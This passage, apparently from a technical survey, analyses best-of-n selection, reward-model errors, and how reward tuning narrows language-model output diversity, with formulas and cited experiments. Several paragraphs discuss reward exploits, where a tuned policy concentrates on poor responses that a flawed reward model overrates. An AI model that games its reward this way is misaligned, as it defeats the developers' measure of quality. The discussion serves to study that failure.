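More sampling doesn't remove the shortfall. When n is very large, selection always returns the best output, and the fresh sample is that same output with probability ε. Those comparisons tie and count as half a win, so the win rate approaches 1 − ε/2. That limit is 0.95 for ten equally likely outputs and 0.75 for two. If a model already gives its best output 90% of the time, selection can't win more than 55% of comparisons against fresh samples. A low win rate is therefore weak evidence about the quality of the selection, because the original model may already have been good at the task.

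### Removing duplicates before scoring

Since copies can't raise the highest score, a system with a deterministic reward model can drop exact duplicates before scoring. The winner stays the same unless different responses tie for first place. With ten equally likely outputs and n = 16, the reward model scores 8.1 responses on average instead of 16. The system still has to generate all 16, and its highest possible score is still that of the best of the ten outputs.

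Three cases need more care:

- When several responses share the top score, as they often do under a pass-or-fail check, a random pick from all the samples favours the response with the most copies. After deduplication each distinct response has the same chance.
- Some scorers are random, such as a language model that writes out a judgement at a positive temperature. Copies then get several attempts at a lucky score, and deduplication removes an advantage that has nothing to do with quality.
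- Dropping semantic duplicates can change the winner even with a deterministic scorer, because the discarded paraphrase might have scored higher than the one the system kept.

It is also worth storing how often each response occurred, since some of the selection rules below use the counts.

### A reward model that makes mistakes

In the simplest model of an imperfect scorer, each score is the response's true quality plus an independent error. If quality and error are normally distributed among responses to the same prompt, with standard deviations s and e, the scores have a standard deviation of √(s² + e²). The highest of n scores is then on average m_n × √(s² + e²) above the mean, where m_n is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws.

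Part of that lead is luck. Gao and colleagues show that under these assumptions a fraction s²/(s² + e²) of a high score's lead reflects true quality, and the rest reflects error. Multiplying the lead by this fraction gives

true gain = m_n × s² / √(s² + e²)

For n = 16, m_n is 1.77. With e = 0.5 and s = 1, the true gain is 1.58. If the responses become more alike, so that s falls to 0.5 while e stays the same, the gain falls to 0.62.

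Halving the spread in quality, s, removes about 60% of the gain. With a perfect reward model, it would remove 50%, but this reward model also ranks less accurately when the candidates are closer together. The chance that it orders a random pair correctly drops from 85% to 75%, although its errors are no larger than before. If its errors were much larger than s, halving s would remove about three quarters of the gain. Because m_n grows so slowly, bringing the gain back to 1.58 with the narrower set would take about 150,000 samples per prompt.

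*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) uses the same normality assumptions to relate a reward model's accuracy on pairs of responses to the quality lost under best-of-n. The example above suggests that accuracy on a benchmark will overstate how well the reward model selects among one model's samples for a single prompt if the benchmark's responses are more varied than those samples.

Exact duplicates reduce the gain by lowering m_n. Sixteen draws from ten equally likely outputs have an average maximum of 1.43, compared with 1.77 for sixteen distinct outputs, so with s = 1 and e = 0.5 the gain is 1.28.

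### Similar responses with similar errors

The formula also assumes that the errors are independent, which is doubtful for near-identical responses. If a reward model overrates one response for its confident tone, it will probably overrate a paraphrase with the same tone.

An error that all the candidates share doesn't affect which one is selected, because it adds the same amount to every score. If the errors of any two candidates have correlation c, the e in the formula becomes e × √(1 − c). In the narrower set above, a correlation of 0.75 reduces e from 0.5 to 0.25, which raises the gain from 0.62 to 0.79. This is half of the original 1.58, so the gain falls only in proportion to the spread, and the reward model's accuracy on pairs stays at 85%.

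Sharing helps less when responses fall into a few groups. Suppose there are two equally likely groups, and all members of a group have the same quality and the same error. Sixteen samples then amount to one comparison between two candidates. With s = 1 and e = 0.5 across groups, the gain is about 0.50, and drawing more samples doesn't increase it. Extra samples from an overrated group don't average out its error, because they all share it.

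The least favourable case is a set of paraphrases that are equally good, so s is zero, but score differently because of their phrasing. With e = 0.5, the top-rated of sixteen paraphrases scores 0.88 above average but is no better than the rest. A developer who tracked only the reward-model score would mistake this for a substantial improvement.

### Errors with longer tails

In the normal model, true quality always rises with n, even if slowly. Gao and colleagues saw it rise and then fall in their experiments. They concluded that either the errors had a different distribution or some other mechanism caused the fall.

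In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) worked out which kinds of reward-model error make true quality fall. They plot average true quality against the percentile of the reward-model score. The average true quality of best-of-n outputs is a weighted average of this curve, with weight n × uⁿ⁻¹ at percentile u (written as a fraction), so a large n puts nearly all the weight near the top. At n = 64, almost half of the weight lies above the 99th percentile. A reward model that fails only in its top percentile can therefore score well on ordinary accuracy measures and still perform badly at best-of-64.

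Their main result covers tasks where true quality has an upper limit.

| Errors | Quality of the selected response as n grows |
|---|---|
| Normal | rises towards the best possible |
| Laplace, with exponential tails | rises to a plateau below the best |
| Heavy-tailed, such as Student's t | eventually returns to the average |
| Normal, but most variable for poor responses | can end below the average |

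This happens because a very high score can come from either a good response or a large upward error. If errors are normally distributed, an even larger error is far less likely, so an extreme score is strong evidence of quality. If the distribution has heavy tails, a larger error is nearly as likely as a slightly smaller one, so an extreme score is almost no evidence of quality. In the last row, poor responses have the most variable errors, so they produce most of the extreme scores.

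In simulations with up to 512 samples, quality eventually fell in all 24 settings where the errors had a t distribution with between 2.5 and 6 degrees of freedom. In one of these settings, selection failed even though rank accuracy was 0.828. Gui, Shao and colleagues tested real reward models on public sets of 32 responses per prompt from four language models and found few failures, all of them in code generation. But sets of 32 are too small to test what happens with more samples. A flaw confined to the top 0.1% of responses has little effect until the number of samples approaches a thousand.

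### Fewer outputs, fewer flaws to find

Best-of-n can return only what the original model generates. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) points out that its ability to find a rare exploit, meaning a poor response with a high score, depends on the exploit's probability under that model and on the number of draws. The coverage formula applies to exploits as it does to correct answers. An exploit with a probability of 1 in 1,000 turns up in 1.6% of sets of sixteen samples and in 63% of sets of a thousand. If the model becomes narrower and the probability falls to 1 in 100,000, the exploit turns up in only 1% of sets of a thousand.

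In the ten-output example, selection from unlimited samples returns the highest-scoring of the ten outputs, which is equivalent to best-of-10 from a model that never repeats. Repetition therefore caps the effective n at 10. This cap loses some of the potential gain if true quality would peak at n = 100, but it prevents most of the decline if true quality would peak at n = 4.

Such early peaks do occur. Gui, Shao and colleagues generated 256 answers to each of 500 competition mathematics problems with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then scored them with several reward models. When the Tulu reward model's input contained the answers but not the questions, accuracy peaked at n = 4 and was six percentage points lower at n = 256. When the input contained both, accuracy peaked at n = 64, with no statistically supported fall afterwards. Replacing the question with a masked placeholder also removed the clear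 fall, so missing information wasn't the whole cause.

The cap can also make a fitted curve misleading. For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues modelled true reward as d × (α − βd), where α and β are fitted constants and d is the square root of the KL divergence from the formula. This curve peaks and then falls as n grows. If a model has few distinct outputs, the formula's KL keeps rising after the selected response has stopped changing. The curve would then predict a continuing decline while the true reward stays constant.

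Low diversity does not protect a model whose common outputs include the exploit. Wahi notes that a small change in a policy can concentrate probability on a flaw that was already easy to reach. Nearly every set of samples then contains the exploit, and a narrow model produces few alternatives that the reward model could score higher.

### How many samples to draw

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, put the benefit and the risk of further sampling into one bound. They compare best-of-n with a better target policy, and measure how well the original model covers it with a coverage coefficient:

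C = average of p_target / p_original, over responses drawn from the target

If the target always gives one particular response, and the original model gives it with probability p, then C = 1/p. That is the average number of samples needed to draw it once. The reward model's typical error, ε, is the root-mean-square difference between its score and the true reward over the original model's responses. With rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, best-of-n falls short of the target by at most

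C/n + ε × √n

The first term falls with more samples because they are more likely to include a good response. The second rises because they are also more likely to include rare responses, on which the reward model's error can be much larger than usual. If the reward model's typical error is ε, its error on a response with probability q can be as large as ε/√q. When ε is 0.05, the error can be at most 0.16 on a response with probability 1/10, but it can be as large as 1, the entire range of the reward, on a response with probability 1/400.

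For a given average error, a narrow model limits how large the reward model's error can be on any one output. If ten outputs are equally likely, an average error of 0.05 rules out a catastrophic error on any of them. With a broad model, the same average could still include catastrophic errors on some outputs.

The number of samples that balances the two terms is proportional to (C/ε)^(2/3), so a target that is eight times harder to reach needs about four times as many samples. The formula doesn't give an actual number because its constants are unstated. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests that reward-model errors dominate somewhere beyond 64 to 256 samples, but the peak at n = 4 above shows that a particular reward model can depart widely from any such rule.

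Narrowing the outputs can raise or lower C. If the best response starts with a probability of 1%, C is 100. Training that raises this probability to 20% cuts C to 5, while training that lowers it to 0.1% raises C to 1,000. Both changes might reduce the effective number of outputs by the same amount, so a developer can't tell from a diversity score alone whether selection will get easier or harder.

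Huang and colleagues also prove that the rising term reflects actual loss in some cases, and that best-of-n can lose more than necessary even at the best n. In those cases its loss shrinks like ε^(2/3), whereas the best possible method has a loss proportional to ε. Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, weights each response in proportion to how far its score exceeds a threshold, gives no weight to responses below the threshold, and draws a response according to those weights. A separate parameter sets how cautious the rule is, so additional samples approximate the same cautious policy more closely instead of shifting selection toward more extreme scores.

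The tests of both methods used 8,192 samples per prompt from Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model. The prompts came from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The figures are changes in accuracy relative to the original model, in per cent.

| Reward model | Best-of-n | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4B parameters) | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| GEMMA-RM (2B) | +4.1 | +5.6 |
| LLAMA-RM (3B) | +12.1 | +12.0 |
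| ARMO-RM (7B) | +13.1 | +12.4 |

The cautious rule helped with the weakest reward model and made little difference with the stronger ones. Many differences on the other tasks were within the margin of error. The comparison also favours the cautious rule, because the researchers tuned its caution parameter but held n at 8,192 for best-of-n.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, dispute the conclusion that best-of-n is suboptimal. They measure how often the reward model misorders pairs rather than its squared error, because multiplying every score by ten changes the squared error but not the selected response. They also judge outcomes by win rate, because developers train most reward models on comparisons. On these measures, they prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. A very large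 n still does harm, so they propose returning a random response from the top 1/M of the samples, which is the top four when n = 64 and M = 16.

Repeated outputs weaken both results. The lower bound behind the optimality claim assumes that no single response has a positive probability, which rules out repeats. The remedy relies on the top responses being different. If the top four are copies of one overrated response, picking among them at random still returns that response.

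### Softening the choice

Soft best-of-n picks a sample at random with weights proportional to e^(β × reward), so lower-scoring candidates have a chance. Each copy carries its own weight, which gives frequent responses an advantage they lack in ordinary best-of-n. Suppose fifteen of sixteen samples are copies of a response with reward 0.5, and the last has reward 1. Ordinary best-of-n always returns the last one. Soft best-of-n returns it only 15% of the time with β = 2 and 78% with β = 8. Removing duplicates first to save computation doesn't change what ordinary best-of-n returns, but in soft best-of-n it would raise the 15% to 73%.

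The extra weight on frequent responses can help or hurt, depending on the reward model. Aminian and colleagues generated responses with Olmo-2 1B, a small open model, to prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. They selected among up to 256 samples and had a language model judge how harmless the results were. With a weak reward model, ordinary best-of-n got worse at large n, and choosing less strictly by reward reduced the decline. In their theory, ordinary best-of-n is the better method if the reward model has no errors.

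Their theory also ties the risk to how common the top responses are. As n grows without limit, the bound on what best-of-n loses approaches

largest error × (√C_score + √C_true)

where C_score is one divided by the original model's total probability of the responses that the reward model likes best, and C_true is the same for the responses that are truly best. If both probabilities are 1/10, the multiplier is 6.3. If both are 1/1,000, it is 63. Unlike the bound from Huang and colleagues, this one stays finite, but it depends on the largest error on any response, which developers can rarely measure. It also assumes that rescaled rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, which can be only roughly true for a model with few outputs.

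Another approach subtracts a penalty from each output's score before choosing one. In *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) interpret such penalties as protection against the worst reward-model error within a given set of possible errors. In their experiments, a simple penalty based on sentence length did better than the earlier, more elaborate penalties.

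### Using repetition as evidence

Deduplication throws away information that may be useful. If 900 of 2,000 samples end in the same answer, that might itself be a reason to trust it. Best-of-Majority, a method from Di, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-Majority*, combines this idea with a reward model:

1. Draw n responses and count how often each answer occurs.
2. Discard every answer whose share of the samples is below a threshold.
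3. Score the remaining answers with the reward model.
4. Return the highest-scoring answer, or the top k if the task allows several attempts.

The argument for the threshold is that the reward model was probably trained on few examples of responses that the language model rarely gives, so its scores for them are less reliable. Under assumptions like those of Huang and colleagues, the method's guarantee doesn't get worse as n grows. Discarding rare answers before scoring also reduces the number of reward-model calls.

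Di and colleagues tested Best-of-Majority on mathematics problems with two Qwen models, drawing up to 2,000 samples per problem. With the larger model, Qwen3-4B, Best-of-Majority beat both best-of-n and plain majority voting on MATH-500 at every k they tried. On harder competition problems, best-of-n tended to get worse as n rose from 100 to 2,000, while Best-of-Majority stayed roughly level and beat both alternatives from n = 200 onwards.

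The way the researchers scored answers may have contributed to this result. For both best-of-n and their own method, they grouped equivalent answers and used each group's average score. An answer that occurs 500 times gets the average of 500 scores, while an answer that occurs once gets a single noisy score that may be high by luck. Larger samples contain more of these one-off answers, which the threshold removes. Standard best-of-n scores individual responses, so the advantage over it may differ in size.

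Best-of-Majority's threshold can keep a good answer that a vote would reject. Suppose the best answer has a probability of 0.1 and a quality of 1, and two mediocre answers each have a probability of 0.45 and a quality of 0.5. A majority vote picks a mediocre answer. So does a vote weighted by exact quality, since the best answer scores 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 and each mediocre one scores 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.225. Di and colleagues prove that voting can fail this way no matter how many samples it uses. With a threshold of 0.075, Best-of-Majority would keep all three answers, and an accurate reward model would choose the best one.

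The method fails when the correct answer is rarer than the threshold. In most of the experiments that varied n, the threshold was 0.005, or ten appearances in 2,000 samples. A correct answer with a probability of 0.003 has a 99.8% chance of appearing at least once in those samples. But it appears fewer than ten times in about 92% of runs, and the method discards it before the reward model scores it. Larger samples make this worse, because the observed share settles closer to 0.003. The theoretically correct threshold depends on the probability of the best answer, which is unknown for the problems where selection would be most useful.

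Repetition is evidence of correctness only if the language model gives right answers more often than wrong ones, at least among the answers that pass the threshold. Drawing more independent samples from the same model measures more precisely what it tends to answer, but adds no information about whether that answer is correct. In the earlier example of the sum of the primes below 20, all sixteen responses gave the same wrong answer, which would pass any frequency threshold.

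The argument about unfamiliar responses also has a gap, because a response that is rare for one language model may not be rare in the reward model's training data, particularly if that data came from other models. The reward model in these experiments, AceMath-7B-RM, was trained on the output of several language models.

The method can't work on exact text for open-ended writing, because long responses almost never repeat and the threshold would discard everything. Grouping responses by content would make the counts usable, but appearing in half of a model's short stories doesn't make a plot better.

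## Why tuning against a reward leaves less for later selection

Selection gains less from a narrow policy, and tuning is one of the main reasons a policy becomes narrow. Tuning also shifts probability towards high-scoring responses, as best-of-n does, so the average sample from a tuned model already has some of the improvement that best-of-n would have provided.

### How tuning reweights responses

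In RLHF, developers look for the policy π that maximizes

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π_ref is the reference policy and β sets how heavily the objective penalizes distance from it. For each prompt, exactly one policy achieves the maximum:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here r(y) is the reward of response y, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) rewrites the objective for any policy π as β × [ln Z − KL(π ‖ π*)]. Since ln Z is the same for every policy and KL divergence is never negative, the objective is highest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when π equals π*.

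Z cancels when one compares two responses, a and b:

π*(a)/π*(b) = π_ref(a)/π_ref(b) × exp((r(a) − r(b))/β)

With β = 0.5, a one-point lead in reward multiplies a response's odds against another by e², or about 7.4. With β = 0.1, it multiplies them by about 22,000. (In soft best-of-n, β multiplied the reward, so a high β there corresponds to a low β here.)

### When a smaller gain is not a loss

In the earlier success-or-failure example, tuning raised the success rate from 0.5 to 0.881. That is the exact optimum for β = 0.5 when a success earns a reward of 1 and a failure earns 0, since the odds of success rise from 1 to 7.39. If the scorer always recognizes a success, best-of-4 then gives these results:

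| | Single sample | Best of 4 | Selection gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0.5 | 0.9375 | 0.44 |
| After tuning | 0.881 | 0.9998 | 0.12 |

The gain from selection falls by almost three quarters. It had to fall, because the tuned model already succeeds 88% of the time without selection, which leaves only 12 percentage points to gain. The tuned model is still better than the original with or without selection. With selection, it fails on about one prompt in 5,000, compared with one in 16 for the original.

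Tuning can also increase the gain. For a success rate p and n samples, the gain is (1 − p) − (1 − p)ⁿ. With four samples, it is largest when p is about 0.37. On a hard prompt where tuning raises p from 0.05 to 0.2, the gain grows from 0.14 to 0.39.

The result is much worse if tuning lowers the chance of the right answer on some prompt from 0.10 to 0.01. Coverage at 16 samples then drops from 0.81 to 0.15, and getting back to 0.81 would take 168 samples. The selection gain also falls steeply, from 0.71 to 0.14, so a developer would have to check single-sample accuracy and coverage, not just the gain, to tell this prompt from the one where tuning worked.

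If the reward always favours right answers, an exact optimum raises their odds, so it can't do this kind of damage. But with β = 0.5, a reward model that scored wrong answers 1.2 points higher than right ones would cause exactly this drop. Imperfect training could also cause it, if learning on other prompts changes how the model answers this one.

### Entropy and the spread of rewards

Selection depends on how much the samples' rewards vary. Entropy can fall without reducing that variation, so a drop in entropy does not necessarily mean that selection will stop working.

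In the simplest case, tuning removes only variety among responses that earn the same reward, which doesn't affect selection. If a model gives one right and one wrong answer equally often, each in 100 equally likely wordings, its entropy is 5.3 nats. Tuning that left one wording of each, still equally likely, would cut the entropy to 0.69 nats without changing how well selection for correctness works.

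Entropy can also fall because probability moves from many poor responses to a rare good one. Suppose a prompt has one right answer with probability 0.05 and 95 wrong ones with probability 0.01 each. Tuning with β = 0.5 lowers the entropy from 4.52 to 3.87 nats, but it raises the right answer's probability to 0.28 and the gain from best-of-4 from 0.14 to 0.45.

When rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation s, the reweighting formula raises the average reward by s²/β and leaves the standard deviation unchanged. With s = 1 and β = 0.5, the average rises by 2, and best-of-16 still adds another 1.77. If all the responses were equally likely before tuning, their entropy falls by 2 nats. However, a real model has a best response for each prompt, so once tuning has put most of the probability on the best few, the standard deviation shrinks and best-of-16 adds less.

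In *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025) added an entropy bonus to the training objective and measured the effect on pass@8. Pass@8 rose by 3.4% on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle with an average of 15.7 different correct solutions per problem, but fell by 9.0% on logic puzzles with an average of 1.5. The logic puzzles had so few correct solutions that most of the extra variety was probably in wrong answers.

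### Concentration built into the objective

Researchers have proposed several explanations for why tuning concentrates outputs. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) trace the problem to the training objective. They argue that the policy that maximizes this objective is often narrow, so even perfect training would often produce a narrow policy.

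They give two reasons, both of which follow from the ratio formula. First, when β is small, small differences in reward become enormous differences in probability. At β = 0.001, which they describe as a common setting, a lead of 0.1 in reward multiplies a response's odds by e¹⁰⁰, a number with 44 digits. Second, responses with equal rewards keep their original odds relative to each other. If one correct solution was a hundred times rarer than another before tuning, it remains so afterwards, whatever the value of β.

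The formula also predicts when a better but rarer response overtakes a more common one. In a small simulated problem, one response had a reward of 0.75, and another had a reward of 1 but was about 6.7 times rarer under the reference policy. The formula predicted a switch at β = 0.132, and the optimal policy switched its preference between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open language model, to output a random integer that was either 1 or 2. Either number in the right format earned a reward of 1, and anything else earned 0. With the ordinary objective, the model ended up giving only one of the two numbers in all but one of the runs. In most of those runs it was 1, which the base model already preferred.

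That result is more extreme than the theory predicts. Since both answers earn the same reward, the optimum keeps the base model's odds between them, so a model that started at 70 to 30 should have stayed there. Unless the base model almost never wrote 2, something in training must have removed the rarer answer.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion from the same formula, that regularization prevents mode collapse. It proves that the regularized optimum gives some probability to every output the reference policy can produce. Both results are correct, but they use different standards. A response with a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ is still possible, but it will almost certainly not appear in any practical number of samples.

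Researchers also disagree about how much the type of KL penalty matters. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) partly blame the usual "reverse" KL, which averages over the new policy's outputs and is reputed to favour a few of them. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that this reputation comes from models too simple to match their target. They also show that a "forward" penalty, which averages over the reference policy's outputs, has a different optimum but still leaves equally rewarded responses at their original odds relative to each other.

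Dymetman's analysis of pass-or-fail rewards suggests how to reconcile the two positions. As β approaches zero, the exact optimum approaches the "filtered model", which is the base model with all incorrect outputs removed. The filtered model keeps the original odds among correct answers, and so keeps all their variety. But a language model can't represent every distribution, so it may only approximate the optimum. In that case, a small β favours a higher success rate over a closer match to the filtered model.

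In Dymetman's example, three of five outputs are correct. One policy is correct 93% of the time and nearly matches the filtered model's proportions. Another is correct 98% of the time but gives the same answer 88% of the time. With his figures, the second policy scores higher on the objective once the penalty weight β is below about 0.064. Without any penalty, a policy that always gave the same correct answer would score as well as the filtered model.

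### Feedback during training

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, look instead at what happens step by step when training maximizes average reward. They study a model that chooses directly among outcomes, with a softmax turning its scores into probabilities. Under ideal gradient ascent, the odds between outcomes i and j change at the rate

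d/dt ln(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

where a is the advantage, meaning an outcome's reward minus the current average reward. Each outcome's advantage counts in proportion to its current probability, so common outcomes get a larger push than rare ones that are just as good. Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, and the rest are wrong. The average reward is 0.4, so both correct answers have an advantage of 0.6, but their pushes are 0.18 and 0.06. The more common answer pulls ahead, which makes its next push larger still.

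In the clearest test, an agent moved through a grid to one of two endpoints with the same reward. There were 35 paths to endpoint A and 7 to endpoint B. The agent was trained with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common reinforcement learning method that compares each response with others sampled for the same prompt, plus a bonus for entropy. It found both endpoints early on, so a lack of exploration can't explain why nearly all of its runs finished at A by the end of training.

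The researchers also trained language models on HypoSpace, a benchmark whose problems each have a known, finite set of valid answers. Models trained with GRPO recovered 16% of the valid answers in causal inference, 32% in 3D reconstruction and 10% in genetic interactions. When the researchers divided each reward by how often its outcome occurred in the group, the figures rose to 44%, 90% and 61%. This change targets the proposed cause directly, so the improvement is good evidence that frequency weighting matters. However, the experiment compares two kinds of training and doesn't measure how many answers the models could recover beforehand.

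A follow-up paper, *Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (Shekhawat, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), found the same pattern in a navigation task with four equally high reward peaks. GRPO put all of its probability on one peak, but it earned a higher average reward than the methods that covered all four because its samples clustered tightly around the top. A developer watching only the reward curve would not have noticed that GRPO was missing the other three peaks.

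Sinha and colleagues call collapse inevitable, even between equally good outcomes, and describe it as exponential. The equation gives a weaker result for equally good outcomes, because the advantage that two correct answers share shrinks towards zero as the model stops making mistakes, and the drift between them slows. The equation describes training without a KL penalty. With a penalty and exact optimization, the odds would settle at a finite value.

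### Which solutions the training samples contain

In practice, training uses only a limited number of samples. Gai and colleagues prove that this creates a "selection bias" in which a correct solution that the base model rarely produces is less likely to be sampled, and so less likely to earn a reward. With eight samples, a solution with probability 0.2 appears at least once 83% of the time, while one with probability 0.01 does so 8% of the time.

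The effect on the final policy can be large. Suppose these two solutions are equally good, no others are correct, and β = 0.5. If training samples both, their probabilities rise to 0.63 and 0.03, and the ratio stays at 20 to 1. If it samples only the common one, that solution's probability rises to 0.65 while the other's falls to 0.004, and the ratio grows to 148 to 1.

Gai and colleagues also describe a "reinforcement bias", in which the probability a correct solution gains is proportional to the probability it started with. The probability of every correct solution therefore grows by the same factor, and their relative odds stay the same, as in GX-Chen and colleagues' result for equal rewards. Since this bias alone doesn't narrow the set of correct solutions, the narrowing in this account comes from the correct solutions that training misses.

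The evidence on mathematics and puzzle tasks is partly indirect. In one comparison, a model trained with GRPO beat its base model by 9.5 points on pass@1 and 9.1 on pass@512. The advantage almost vanished at 2,048 samples, and at 8,192 the trained model was 3.8 points behind. Training would produce this pattern if it made common solutions more likely and rare ones less likely, but other causes could too. The loss wouldn't matter for best-of-16 here, because the trained model was still 7.5 points ahead at 16 samples.

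*Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) gives some support for the mechanism. In its experiments, learning from correct samples sharpened existing reasoning patterns, while learning from incorrect ones encouraged exploration. Gai and colleagues' theory has the same asymmetry, because in it training pushes hardest against the most common errors and so flattens the distribution over wrong answers.

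### Training on problems the model can already solve

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) accept that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) favours common solutions, and ask when this does more harm than good. Their answer depends on how quickly coverage, the chance that at least one sample is correct, approaches 100%. If a model's true success rate on a problem is 1/8, its coverage at 256 samples is already above 99.999%. More training on that problem can barely increase this coverage, but it can still concentrate the model on fewer solutions.

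One success in eight is weaker evidence than that calculation suggests. A model that solves a problem only 0.5% of the time will occasionally succeed in eight attempts, and its chance of solving that problem at least once in 256 samples is only 72%. Allowing for this uncertainty, Chen and colleagues estimate that further training on a problem with one success is worth about 3% as much as training on a problem with none.

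Researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through mathematics problems, with eight attempts per problem and no KL penalty. The share of problems with seven or eight correct attempts grew from 16.0% to 64.3%. On two harder benchmarks, the last 15 passes raised average pass@1 only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The trained model solved some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it failed in all 256 attempts on a larger number that the base model had solved.

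Another test restricted training to problems with a particular number of successes in eight attempts. Training only on problems with no successes raised pass@256 above the base model's level on both hard benchmarks. Training on problems with more successes produced progressively larger declines. This is stronger evidence of cause than the curves over time because the researchers chose which problems to train on, but it comes from one training set and from models of around 7 billion parameters.

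### Where the explanations conflict

Much of the disagreement disappears once one separates the policy that training aims for from the path it takes. GX-Chen and colleagues and Dymetman describe the target. Sinha and colleagues and Gai and colleagues describe forces that act along the way, and Chen and colleagues identify the problems on which those forces bring no benefit in coverage. The explanations do make different predictions about two correct answers with equal rewards that start at odds of 20 to 1:

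| Cause | Odds after training |
|---|---|
| Exact optimum with a KL penalty | 20 to 1 |
| Feedback from average reward, no penalty | keep rising, but more slowly as failures become rare |
| Limited sampling that misses the rarer answer (β = 0.5) | 148 to 1 |
| Continued training on a solved problem | rise further with no gain in coverage |

The "1 or 2" experiment ended far from even odds in nearly every run, which fits the middle rows better than the first row. So for pass-or-fail rewards, the training process seems to cause more of the narrowing than the objective does. With a learned reward model, scores rarely tie, and the objective alone can concentrate the policy on a few top-scoring responses if β is small. Narrowing under a learned reward model is the more direct threat to best-of-n, because training and selection may use the same scores and favour the same responses.

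Sinha and colleagues say that a KL penalty only delays collapse, but the exact optimum with a penalty never collapses completely. Training on solved problems can't fully explain the loss of coverage, because GRPO doesn't learn from groups in which every answer is correct, yet it also lost coverage at 256 samples in Chen and colleagues' experiments.

Other causes may contribute. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) lists biases from the model's architecture and from clipping, and proposes that accumulating variance gradually degrades the target distribution. Clipping limits how much one update can change a token's probability. With a common limit of 20%, an update has no incentive to raise a token's probability from 0.01 beyond 0.012, but it can raise another's from 0.5 to 0.6.

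### Groups that give no learning signal

Lack of variety limits training in much the same way as it limits selection. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of responses and calculates an advantage for each:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If every response in a group earns the same reward, each reward equals the group's average, and the group gives no signal about which responses to make more likely. Best-of-n can't use the reward to choose among them either. Eight different solutions that are all correct have the same effect as eight identical ones.

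With a pass-or-fail reward and G samples, the chance of such a group is p^G + (1 − p)^G. The two earlier examples give the following figures for groups of eight:

| | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Success rises from 0.5 to 0.881 | 0.8% | 36% |
| Success falls from 0.10 to 0.01 | 43% | 92% |

In the first row, the signal disappears mostly because the model has learned the task. The second row is a more serious problem because the model gets very little signal on the prompt where it most needs to improve.

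Zheng, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *First Return, Entropy-Eliciting Explore*, note that as training goes on, more prompts produce responses that all earn the same reward. Each batch then contains fewer useful prompts, which makes the updates noisier. The researchers discard these prompts to avoid wasting updates on them, but only after the system has used compute to generate the responses.

Groups with only wrong answers can still be useful if the training method doesn't subtract the group average. Chen and colleagues' training on problems with no successes could help because every response received a reward of −1. Each update therefore made the sampled wrong answers less likely and left more probability for other responses.

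Learned reward models create the opposite problem, because their scores rarely tie exactly and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences. If half of a group scores 0.50 and the other half 0.51, the advantages are −1 and +1, the same as if the scores had been 0 and 1. When the responses are paraphrases of equal quality, the 0.01 gap is reward model error, but training still reinforces the higher-scoring phrasing as strongly as it would a much better response.

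## Measurements of diversity lost in post-training

Theory can explain why tuning narrows a policy, but how much it narrows depends on the training data, the starting model and the length of training. To measure this, researchers sample several responses to each prompt before and after a stage of training and compare how varied the two sets are.

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison of 7-billion-parameter models trained by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate example responses, and by RLHF with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Skobelev and colleagues report that, in this comparison, RLHF made summaries less varied both for a single text and across texts, on several measures of wording and meaning, but made no meaningful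 difference for instruction following. The variety for a single prompt matters for best-of-n, which only compares responses to the same prompt.

### What the metrics capture

The simplest metrics count distinct n-grams, where an n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* uses a version that corrects for length. It divides the number of different n-grams in a set of responses, U, by the number that random draws from the vocabulary would be expected to give:

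score = U / (V × [1 − (1 − 1/V)^T])

T is the total number of n-grams and V is the vocabulary size. With 5,000 n-grams and a vocabulary of 100,000, the denominator is 4,877, so the score is close to U/T. The formula pools all the responses, so a model that repeats phrases within each response scores low even if its responses differ from one another.

Embedding distance attempts to measure how much responses differ in meaning. A separate model converts each response into a vector, and the score is one minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs of vectors. The score is 0 when all the responses have the same vector.

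The Vendi score turns the same similarities into an effective number of different outputs. It puts the pairwise similarities in a matrix, divides by the number of outputs, K, and takes the exponential of the entropy of the eigenvalues. The result is 1 if all the outputs are identical and K if they have nothing in common. The Vendi score gives rare outputs more weight than the inverse of the collision probability does. If twelve of sixteen outputs are copies of one text and four are copies of an unrelated text, the score is 1.75, while the inverse of the collision probability is 1.6.

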